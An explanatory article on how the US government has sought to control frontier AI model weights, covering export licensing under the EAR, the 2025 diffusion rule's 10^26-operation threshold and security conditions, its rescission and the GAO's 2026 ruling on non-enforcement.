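# State control over frontier AI model weights through export rules, licensing and pre-release testing

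## Model weights, export licenses and degrees of state control

An AI model's weights are the numbers that make the model work. They are produced by training and stored as a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. State control over weights consists of the powers and practices governments use to require official permission for moving, sharing or publishing that file. Such control took legal form in January 2025, when the United States announced a license requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models, those whose developers keep the weights private and sell access instead. The government abandoned the requirement four months later without having enforced it. In June 2026 it turned to export controls again and placed two models from the AI company Anthropic under a license requirement for 18 days. Governments have also arranged to test models before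 release, and legislators have drafted bills that would license the models themselves.

### The file and the service

A model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on a user's input. The developer first designs the architecture, which is the choice and arrangement of those operations. The model's weights are numbers that set how strongly each intermediate result counts in computing the next. Before training, the program produces nonsense. During training, the developer feeds large amounts of data through it, scores the outputs, and adjusts each weight slightly so that later outputs score better. A single weight does very little on its own. The finished model's abilities lie in the whole set, which in a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can run to hundreds of billions of weights or more.

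The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which introduced the January 2025 requirement, explains why the rule controls model weights rather than code. The bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. It reasoned that basic architectures and supporting code are often already public, and that a competitor who lacks them may find it much easier to reverse-engineer them than to train new weights. Training takes large clusters of advanced chips, and anyone who copies the weights gets the result without paying for the training.

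BIS also wrote that thieves could send stolen weights anywhere in the world "instantaneously", which is a slight exaggeration. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. The recipient still needs chips and software to run the model, but far fewer chips than training required. The owner still has the original file but cannot recall the stolen copy.

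Most people who use a closed-weight model never have access to its weights. They send requests to the developer's servers through an app or an application programming interface (API), and the servers return answers. The developer can log the requests, refuse some of them, or close the account. Someone who has the weights is not subject to these controls and can train the model to stop refusing requests, run it unmonitored, and give copies to others. Developers of open-weight models accept these consequences when they publish the weights for anyone to download.

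The distinction between a model's weights and the service that runs on them is somewhat blurred, because a customer who collects enough of the model's answers can use them to train an imitation, a technique known as distillation. BIS nevertheless relied on that distinction in its 2025 rule, which concerned where weights were physically stored and placed no new restriction on apps or APIs. Hoefer (2026) observes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that export rules are easy to apply to the release of a file but fit awkwardly on a model that responds to prompts in real time. Whether remote use can count as an export is now in dispute.

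### How a US export license works

Congress granted the power to control exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Under the central grant, the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, the President "shall control" the export of items subject to US jurisdiction, their reexport from one foreign country to another, and their transfer within a foreign country to a new user or use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises this power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it can change quickly. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), for example, took effect without prior notice and comment, which ECRA allows.

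A company that wants to send something abroad first checks whether the export regulations cover it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, they cover every item in the United States, US-origin items wherever they are, and some foreign-made items that contain or derive from American technology. A covered item does not necessarily need a license.

Unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution, for example by posting it on an open website. A developer might therefore need a license to send model weights to one customer in Paris, but not to publish the same weights for the whole world. BIS followed this practice in its January 2025 rule, which required no license for open-weight models. However, BIS still controls some encryption software after publication,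 as well as online files that are ready to feed into a machine tool to make a gun.

If no exclusion applies, the company looks for its item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code (the Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN), technical parameters and the reasons for control. A country chart then shows which destinations require a license. Closed model weights had their own entry, ECCN 4E091, from January 2025 until BIS removed it in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An item not on the list can still need a license because of where it is going or who will use it, and virtually everything bound for Cuba needs one.

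Even a listed item may be exported under a license exception, which permits any transfer that meets set conditions. Because some items are not listed and others qualify for exceptions, only a "relatively small percentage" of exports under the EAR require a license application, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 730*. A license requirement for frontier model weights would therefore differ from how most American software is exported.

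US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A company can release technology by letting the person inspect it or by explaining it in conversation. If an Indian engineer reads a controlled design in San Francisco, for example, that counts as an export to India. Permanent residents of the United States are not considered foreign persons. Sharing a password requires the same permission as sharing the technology itself if the person sharing it knows it will give someone unauthorized access to the technology.

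The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that machines execute and people can hardly read. Model weights, as a list of a trillion numbers, resemble object code more than a blueprint, but BIS classified them as technology for its own purposes. The E in 4E091 denotes that category.

The regulations also exempt encrypted files. Sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad does not count as an export if end-to-end encryption of an approved standard protects it, nobody else has the means to decrypt it, and the owner does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo. Under these conditions, a developer could keep an encrypted backup of its model weights in Ireland. The exemption would not cover running the model there to serve Irish customers, because the server needs the decrypted weights.

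Besides these public, general rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose license requirements on individual companies without publishing them. Its *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allows it to tell a company "individually by specific notice" that a particular transaction now needs a license because it carries an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. BIS has similar powers over other dangerous uses. Exporters call the notice an is-informed letter. It can cover items that are not on the control list, and under the military-intelligence provision BIS then reviews any application with a presumption of denial.

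Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes how the Commerce Department usually uses such letters. It has sent them fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment about named customers in China. The letters are not published, but a public rule often follows. A letter of this kind works well against one suspicious buyer, but it doesn't tell other companies what the government considers dangerous, which is a bigger problem when the order is broader.

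When no exception fits, the company applies for a license, which covers only the items, use and parties described in the application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 750* sets the timetable. BIS has nine days to check the application and either decide it or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and one that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days. A dissenting department can then appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, next to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. It has five days to lodge each appeal, and the Advisory Committee and the Review Board each have 11 days to rule. These stages add up to 90 days, the limit for BIS to resolve an application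 or refer it to the President.

In practice a hard case can take longer, because BIS does not count the time it spends investigating the foreign recipient, seeking assurances from another government, or waiting for the applicant during an agreed delay. Under the timetable, a missed deadline does not result in a license.

If BIS intends to deny a license, it sends the applicant a written notice with the legal basis and, as far as national security and foreign policy permit, the reasons. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS announces that it has changed its decision, the denial becomes final on the 45th day, and the applicant then has 45 more days to appeal within the Commerce Department. Courts offer limited help after that, because the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* exempts most functions under ECRA from the provisions companies ordinarily use to ask a judge to set aside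 an agency's decision as arbitrary. The exemption does not mention constitutional claims. BIS may also revoke any license without notice.

### From notice to possession

An export license is one of several degrees of state control over model weights. The table ranks them from weakest to strongest by what the developer can still do without government permission.

| Degree | What the state has | What the developer still decides alone |
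|---|---|---|
| Notice | A report that a model exists or is on its way | Everything else |
| Access for testing | A chance to examine the model | Whether to release it, whatever the testers find |
| Veto over transfer abroad | Power to refuse copies to foreign places or persons | Training, use and sale at home |
| Veto over release | Power to keep the model from the public anywhere | Training and internal use |
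| Possession | The file itself | Whatever the state chooses to leave |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, is an example of notice. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, is a current example of access. Hoefer notes that it evaluates frontier models before release under agreements with the major developers.

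Stronger forms of control do not always include the weaker ones. The power to veto exports does not automatically give a state the right to inspect a model, and a state may test every model without having the right to stop any of them. A state can also have more influence than its formal powers suggest. A developer that has agreed only to testing may delay a release until officials seem satisfied, particularly if it knows they could send an is-informed letter.

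Licensing is legally different from nationalization, though people sometimes describe it as a step in that direction. A license lets the state control a specific act, such as export, while the property stays private. A manufacturer with a BIS license to ship a machine tool to Mumbai still owns the tool, sets the price, and may call off the sale. Under state ownership, the state holds title from the start. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government ownership of all fissionable material in the country, and Congress did not permit private ownership until 1964. Requisition lies between licensing and state ownership. The state takes private property for its own use, usually temporarily and for payment. Britain requisitioned the liner Queen Elizabeth 2 in May 1982 to carry troops to the Falklands War and afterwards returned it to Cunard.

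This last case is less clear for model weights because they can be copied. When a state takes a ship, the shipping line can no longer use it, but a government could take a copy of a model and leave the developer with a file that works as well as before. To prevent further use, the government would also have to order the developer to delete its copy.

American nuclear law controls information more strictly than any export license does. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "restricted data" as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because no official has to classify it. Under the government's interpretation, a physicist who works out the design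 of a bomb component at home, with no public money and no access to secrets, creates restricted data by writing the design down.

The EAR begin to apply to an item when someone is about to transfer it, and they stop applying once it is published. Restricted data, by contrast, is controlled as soon as it exists, and publishing it without permission can be a crime.

Courts have hardly tested the born-secret doctrine. In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had written largely from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

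A rule of this kind for weights would bind a developer from the end of training, before anyone had proposed to sell, send or publish the model. It would also be harder to draft, because the 1954 Act identifies information by subject and the weights of a general-purpose model are not about any particular subject. A legislature would need another criterion, such as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) or performance on a test of dangerous skills, and either can go out of date within a year or two.

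### Five questions for any instrument

Laws, orders and voluntary agreements on AI models often sound alike in summary but differ in the details that determine their force. Five questions reveal these differences.

1. What is covered: the weights, the model as a whole, or access to it? A rule on weights leaves API sales alone. A rule on access can cut off a customer who will never hold the file.

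2. Which act needs permission: training, internal use, transfer or release? A developer may use a powerful model inside the company for months before the public sees it, and a rule on release does nothing about those months.

3. What happens if the state says nothing? American law has examples of both defaults. Companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust agencies, usually wait 30 days, and may close the deal if the agencies take no action. A drug company that hears nothing from the Food and Drug Administration may not sell its new drug. An export license follows the drug model.

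4. Who decides, and by what standard? A developer can check its own training compute against a published number. It cannot check an official's finding of "unacceptable risk", still less a threshold in a classified test.

5. What appeal exists? Speed counts here as much as the right itself. Companies now replace their leading models every few months, so a ruling that arrives a year late may concern a product that nobody wants any more.

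The third question best distinguishes a real license from a consultation. A government that can stop a release only by acting before a deadline has to decide whether to do so. But if the developer must wait for approval, an understaffed office can block a model without anyone concluding that it is dangerous.

### Timeline, January 2025 to November 2026

- January 13, 2025: The diffusion rule takes effect and adds ECCN 4E091 to the control list. BIS gives companies until May 15 to comply.
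- May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the rule and will not enforce it.
- 2026: Executive Order 14409 sets out a voluntary federal review for models with strong cyber capabilities.
- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic, unable to screen users reliably by nationality, switches both off for everyone.
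- Eighteen days later: The license requirement for the two models ends.
- November 19, 2026: BIS formally rescinds the diffusion rule through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and ECCN 4E091 disappears from the regulations.

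## The January 2025 license requirement for closed model weights

Most of the diffusion rule dealt with how many advanced chips each country and company could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a control on model weights because a country that obtained a finished model would no longer need the chips to train it, so the chip limits alone would achieve little. The new entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, had a one-line heading covering the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". Its meaning in practice depended on the notes beneath it and on amendments elsewhere in the export regulations.

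### Counting to 10^26

The entry's technical notes define parameters as any values that a model learns in training. Operations are the mathematical steps of pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) and of any later training, such as fine-tuning. Developers did not have to count the operations used to collect and select the data.

BIS explained the count with a very simple network, a single layer in which every input connects to every output and each connection has one weight. To produce an output, the program multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Working backward from the error to find out how each weight should change takes four more. Training therefore costs six operations per weight for every piece of data, which gives the usual estimate:

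training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data, which for a language model is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) it reads. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 42 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4.0 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13), or about 1.0 × 10^26, just over the entry's threshold. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta published in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters but was trained on only 15.6 trillion tokens. The database *Compute-intensive models* gives its total as 3.8 × 10^25, a little over a third of the threshold.

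The two models are almost the same size, so the difference comes from the amount of training data. A larger model can also fall well below the threshold if it contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. If such a model has a trillion weights but uses 40 billion at a time, training it on 42 trillion tokens takes about 1.0 × 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, although its file is more than twice as large as that of the 400-billion-weight model. The formula is an approximation, and BIS required developers to count every relevant operation, so a company close to the threshold would have had to do the full calculation.

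### Further training and borrowed data

For a closed model, the operations used in each later round of training counted toward the total. If a company fine-tuned a model from 9.5 × 10^25 operations to past the threshold, it would then need a license to send the weights abroad.

BIS set a looser limit for companies that built on published models. A model derived from published weights stayed outside the entry unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a larger training total, whichever was higher. (The cross-reference for this total is unclear but most likely refers to the training of the published model. The rule's preamble gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry is the binding text.) Suppose a published model had been trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. A company could add 2 × 10^25 of its own, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, and still export the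 resulting model freely while keeping it secret. If it added 3 × 10^25, the entry applied.

Another note covered models trained on the output of other models, which would otherwise have been an easy way around the threshold. If more than ten percent of a model's training operations involved unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. If several unpublished models had supplied the data, only the training operations of the largest counted.

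The note could produce odd results. Suppose a closed "teacher" model is trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a smaller "student" is trained with 3 × 10^25, mostly on the teacher's output. The teacher is below the threshold and can be exported anywhere. The student's total is at least 1.1 × 10^26, so it needs a license, although it may well be the weaker model. The note makes more sense as a way to stop a developer from splitting one very large training run into two smaller ones.

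### Published models and a floor that could only rise

The entry did not cover published weights, in keeping with the export regulations' general treatment of published technology. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, so the exemption excluded no known model that the threshold would otherwise have covered. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes BIS for trying to control weights and then exempting most of them, which is misleading as a description of January 2025. The exemption could weaken the control later if developers published models above the threshold.

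BIS prepared for that with a further exclusion, meant to exempt closed models that had fallen behind the best open one, since nobody has much reason to steal a model's weights when a better model can be downloaded. The threshold was the number of operations it would take to train a model as capable as the best open one, using the most efficient published methods. Capability was measured by a combination of widely used benchmarks. Closed models trained with fewer operations than the threshold were exempt.

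If the threshold came to 1.5 × 10^26 operations, for example, the entry no longer covered closed models below it. BIS added that the threshold should not fall as methods improved, so a developer whose model had been exempt would not become subject to the control again.

The test was narrower than BIS's stated aim in the preamble, which was to exempt closed models "less powerful" than the strongest open one. If efficient methods could reproduce that open model with 6 × 10^25 operations, the exclusion would have exempted nothing, because the entry didn't cover models trained with so few operations anyway. A company that had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a worse model would still have needed a license to export it, even though anyone could download the better one.

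A developer could apply the test on its own if it relied on BIS guidance or on a technical opinion from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. It could also ask BIS for a ruling.

### The license, the allied exception and its conditions

Weights that met the definition needed a license for export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country, whatever the destination, including Canada and Britain. BIS wanted a worldwide requirement so that it could attach conditions even where it saw little risk.

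The rule then sorted companies by the location of their headquarters. The favored list was the United States and 18 others. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. The rest were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Poland, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, India and the Gulf states were not on it. BIS would apply a presumption of denial if the end user or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters outside the list. The preamble is inconsistent. One passage applies the presumption of denial to "every license application", and another describes a presumption of approval for listed destinations. The binding text contains only the presumption of denial for companies from outside the list.

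BIS justified this severity by arguing that a mistake would be hard to undo. It gave the example of a terrorist organization that obtains an advanced model's weights and can then use all of the model's capabilities permanently.

Companies from the listed countries would seldom have had to apply for a license. A new license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization would have let them receive controlled weights almost anywhere in the world, except in Macau and in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Exporters had to keep records, but BIS did not require advance notice or reports for weights. The agency would therefore have had no regular information about the transfers it allowed, although it could have blocked those it distrusted.

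The exception came with security conditions for the building, the computers and the staff. The data center had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest approval level for cloud services that handle unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server areas could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time, and it had to follow parts of the Defense Department's building standard for rooms that hold classified material.

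The company had to keep the weights on machines that no other organization used and limit how fast information could leave through each connection to them. If a connection was fast enough to let someone extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. Copying a one-terabyte file in six months takes a steady flow of about 63 kilobytes per second, roughly what a chatbot sends out while writing 300 answers at once, so any popular service would have exceeded that rate.

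The company could not give unescorted access to staff who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of Macau or an embargoed country. Staff who had worked for businesses based there needed extra vetting.

BIS exempted some deemed exports, in which a foreign person sees controlled technology inside the United States. Without this exemption, the rule would probably have been unworkable. Companies from the listed countries did not need a license for their "permanent regular employees," whatever the employees' nationality. An American lab could let an Indian engineer on its permanent staff work with the weights, but it would have needed a license for an Indian academic visiting for the summer. The exemption depended on where a company's ultimate parent was based, so it did not cover the American subsidiary of an Indian company.

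Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule and until January 15, 2026, to meet the security conditions. Companies that moved quickly could use the license exceptions from the start, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS then told its officials not to enforce the requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

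### Weights trained abroad on American chips

A control on American weights alone would have given companies a reason to train elsewhere. BIS therefore added a foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to things made abroad with American technology or equipment. Advanced chips made in Taiwan are usually produced with American design software or manufacturing tools, and existing rules already put such chips under the export regulations. The new provision treated those chips, and the servers that contain them, as a "major component" of a plant, and the weights as what the plant produces. Weights above the threshold were therefore subject to US rules even if no American had handled them and they had never been in the United States.

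A developer could not avoid the provision by finishing a model on other hardware. BIS specified that the provision still applied after fine-tuning or after quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to make the file smaller. The provision did not cover a lab whose chips were made without US technology, but BIS considered it impossible to train a model of this size without advanced chips, and it found that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology.

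The rule treated foreign weights under US jurisdiction the same as American ones, with the same exception for companies from listed countries, so jurisdiction alone did not create a need for a license. The rule would have affected a French lab mainly by adding to its security costs, and when the lab wanted to send its weights to a customer from an unlisted country.

### Five cases

An American lab that copies a controlled model to its own servers in Britain is exporting it, and the exception covers that export. The lab needs no individual license and does not have to tell BIS, but from January 2026 the British facility has to meet the security conditions.

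The same lab now wants a copy in Abu Dhabi. The United Arab Emirates was not on the list, but the exception depended on who received the weights, so an American company could store them in its own data center there under the same conditions as in Britain. Giving the weights to an Emirati company would have required a license, with a presumption of denial. The rule did more to limit weights to American and allied companies than to keep them out of the Gulf.

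The rule did not cover remote use, so a customer in India could use the model over the internet without a license. Developers could therefore sell access to people whom BIS would not have allowed to hold the weights.

A Swiss lab that trained on American chips faced tighter restrictions. It could keep and use its model in Zurich, but it needed a US license to give a copy to another Swiss company, and BIS would presume denial. The same held for putting a copy on the lab's own servers in Germany, because the lab was headquartered in Switzerland. It could, however, send the weights to a French company that met the security conditions.

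The chip provisions might have stopped the lab before that point. Companies that obtained chips under the allied exception had to promise not to rent them out for training a model of this size on behalf of a Swiss company without BIS's permission. The lab could buy chips, but BIS capped what it would license to most unlisted countries at 790 million units each of its own performance measure through 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40 percent of their rated speed, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in roughly two months. A lab with most of Switzerland's allocation could therefore have trained a controlled model, but probably not a series of them.

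Finally, an American lab that published its weights needed no license, however powerful the model. BIS added a sentence to its security guidelines to clarify that they did not prevent intentional publication. Publishing could also have helped the lab's competitors, because if the model was good enough to raise the floor described above, closed models below the new floor would no longer have needed an export license.

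### What stayed outside the requirement

The requirement placed almost no limits on what developers could do with a model inside the United States. An American developer could train a model of any size, use it internally indefinitely, sell copies to other American companies and release it to the American public without asking BIS for permission. The entry gave BIS no authority to inspect a model or delay its launch.

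Two groups inside the country did have to be careful: companies with foreign staff or visitors who fell outside the exemption for permanent employees, and cloud providers. If a provider trained a controlled model for the American subsidiary of an Indian group, for example, BIS told it to treat the job as a warning sign and ask whether the customer planned to export the model. A provider that did not ask risked being an accomplice to an illegal export.

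On the scale from notice to possession, this is a veto over transfer abroad. The five questions come out as follows.

| Question | Answer for ECCN 4E091 |
|---|---|
| What is covered? | Unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations, but not remote access to them |
| Which act needs permission? | Export, reexport, transfer within a foreign country, and disclosure to some foreign persons in the United States |
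| What happens if the state says nothing? | The transfer may not go ahead, unless a license exception covers it |
| Who decides, and by what standard? | BIS, with Defense, Energy and State, by a presumption of denial for companies from outside the listed countries |
| What appeal exists? | The ordinary appeal within the Commerce Department, with little help from the courts |

A developer could check most of this for itself. It knew how many operations it had used in training and could look up where a customer's parent company was based. It could not as easily check whether its model was excluded for being less capable than the best open-weight models, because that exclusion depended on official opinions that BIS did not promise to obtain.

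### Compute as a stand-in for capability

BIS wanted to control capable models, and it chose training compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance. The agency wrote that researchers disagree about whether extra compute is better used for more parameters or more data, but broadly agree that more compute gives a better model for a given architecture. Compute is also a practical measure because developers decide how much to use before they start training. They therefore know months ahead whether the rule will apply, whereas they can't test for dangerous skills until a model exists.

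The agency set the threshold at 10^26 operations because closed models below it were already stored all over the world and foreign developers offered comparable models, so controls on them would have achieved little. Government experts also expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make dangerous activities markedly easier.

The threshold therefore applied almost entirely to future models. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, identifies Grok-3 as the first publicly known model above 10^26. xAI released it in February 2025, a month after the rule took effect. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted two such models in April. The most useful figure for the end of 2026 is still a projection from May 2025, when Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in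 its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is lower, with a median of 81 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI counted only notable models and treated all versions built on one training run as a single model. Under ECCN 4E091 each version would have been a separate controlled file, so the number of files would have been higher.

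Nobody outside the companies can count precisely how many models exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations, because developers often do not disclose their training compute. When Epoch AI listed the largest models in mid-2025, only two had estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26. The likely range for Claude Opus 4 was 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so it may have fallen below the threshold. For many models, Epoch AI had to work backward from benchmark scores, and when it tried this on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Where details of the hardware are public, it can start from the number of chips and the length of the training run, but it still has to guess how heavily the chips were used. BIS could have demanded records from an exporter it suspected, but it would have had little better than these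 estimates for deciding whom to suspect.

The usual objection to compute thresholds is that compute is only one source of capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, optimization techniques and new architectures as ways to get a more capable model from the same number of operations, and concludes that compute works best as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. It also says that methods of measuring compute are unclear, but this applies less to ECCN 4E091, because BIS described its method in some detail. The first objection is a fundamental problem for the entry, because BIS assumed a fixed architecture in its own argument. The entry also did not provide for closer examination, so whether a developer needed a license depended on its model's compute, regardless of whether the model was harmful.

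Reasoning models make the problem worse. They work through a question at length before answering, and this extra computation improves the answers but isn't included in the training total. By 2025, that total therefore already left out part of what made the best models good. Because of this extra computation, Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 from its scores.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective over time. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, describes how the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once somebody has demonstrated it, as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. As the cost falls, more actors have a reason to acquire the capability. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train one year, an equally capable model may take a fraction of that a few years later and fall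 below the threshold.

BIS's partial answer was that keeping American weights from foreign developers achieves little if they can reach the same capability cheaply on their own. This holds for capabilities that have already spread, but not when an American lab finds a much more efficient method before anyone else and trains the best model in the world with 5 × 10^25 operations. That model's weights would be the most worth protecting, and the lab could have sent them to any customer who was not subject to some other restriction.

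BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available, but adjusting the threshold would not have solved the problem. Epoch AI points out that a regulator with a fixed threshold must either cope with a fast-growing number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would have kept the paperwork manageable, but keeping up with more efficient training would have required lowering it. BIS had already explained that it could not go much lower because smaller models were in data centers all over the world.

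## The rescission of May 2025 and four ways to read it

On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying with most of the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced that it was abandoning the entire rule. BIS therefore never had to decide whether to raise or lower its threshold. According to the press release, as summarized in Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had told enforcement officials not to apply the rule. Commerce planned to formalize the rescission with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and to issue a replacement rule later. It gave no date for the replacement.

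In the same press release, Commerce promised tougher controls on chips, and BIS issued three guidance documents alongside it, which the law firm Steptoe describes. In the first, BIS warned companies worldwide that they might break US law by using certain Chinese AI chips, because the makers had probably violated American export controls in producing them. In the second, BIS said that supplying American chips to train models for Chinese companies might need a license if the models could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In the third, it listed eleven signs that a buyer might be diverting chips. None of the documents dealt with the export of weights.

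### The reasons Commerce gave

Commerce said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with regulatory requirements and damaged relations with other countries, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The diplomatic complaint concerned the rule's ranking of countries. Nineteen, including the United States, were in the top tier, and 25 were under embargo. All the others, from Poland to India, were in a second tier and could buy advanced chips only up to a limit.

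None of these complaints from Commerce was specifically about weights, and some applied to the weights control more than others. The security conditions for foreign data centers were burdensome, but so few models were above the threshold in early 2025 that the conditions would have affected hardly any developers at first. The chip requirements, by contrast, applied to everyone who sold or bought advanced chips across a border.

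In principle, the diplomatic complaint applied to weights, because a Polish or Swiss company that wanted its own copy of a controlled model faced a presumption of denial. But developers of closed-weight models seldom share copies, and the company could still use the model over the internet. A government that wanted to build large data centers had much more reason to resent the cap on chips.

### Repeal and non-enforcement

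Commerce published two versions of the press release. In the web version, dated May 13, the department wrote that it had "announced" a rescission, and in the PDF, dated May 12, that it had "initiated" one. The PDF was closer to the legal position, because a regulation stays in force until the agency issues another rule to remove it. BIS had not issued one, although it could have done so quickly.

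Unlike a repeal, a policy of non-enforcement leaves the legal obligation in place. Suppose that in the summer of 2025 an American lab sent a copy of a controlled model to an Emirati company without a license. Under the text of the regulations, the lab would have broken the law. BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was not a license, and a later administration could have withdrawn it and sought a civil penalty, generally within five years of the violation. The lab would have had a good defense, since officials had told the whole industry that they would not enforce the rule. The Emirati company would also have faced a theoretical risk, because the export regulations forbid anyone to use or deal in an item knowing that it was exported illegally. BIS relied on that same prohibition in its guidance on Chinese chips.

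In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and gives legal opinions, to examine the press release under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. That law requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and gives Congress 60 days to disapprove it by a fast procedure. Commerce replied in January 2026 that it had only begun to repeal the diffusion rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Commerce described the instruction to officials as information about how it meant to use its discretion.

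GAO published its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), on May 12, 2026, a year after the date on the PDF. GAO's general counsel treated the two parts of the announcement differently. Commerce had not completed the planned repeal, so Congress had nothing to review yet. But the non-enforcement policy was final. Commerce had not asked for comments on it or planned any further step, and it applied to everyone the diffusion rule covered. The policy therefore counted as a rule, and Commerce should have sent it to Congress.

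Commerce had cited a 2018 Justice Department memorandum that ordered prosecutors to pursue everyone who crossed the border illegally and that GAO had exempted from the Act. GAO answered that the memorandum changed how prosecutors used their resources but left the immigration laws as they were. Commerce, however, had suspended the duties themselves, including the duty to get authorization before exporting controlled weights. Commerce had also weakened its case by telling GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with calling it an internal matter.

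The decision had little practical force. GAO's opinions do not bind Commerce, and a resolution of disapproval needs the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that companies were left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

### Eighteen months on the books

BIS did try to finish the repeal earlier. On February 26, 2026, it sent the White House budget office a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS had written in the official agenda of upcoming rules that it intended to rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule, which left room for keeping the weights entry. It withdrew the draft on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In its regulatory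 plan for 2026, BIS then promised a formal rescission by the end of the fiscal year on September 30, Miller & Chevalier noted.

The rule's uncertain status confused even chip exporters, who had older rules to refer to. Since November 2023, companies had needed a license to send advanced chips to any firm headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The diffusion rule had moved that requirement to a different section of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. In June 2026 BIS told them that it did, as Holland & Knight (2026) reported. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, described the effect of non-enforcement as a return to the earlier control.

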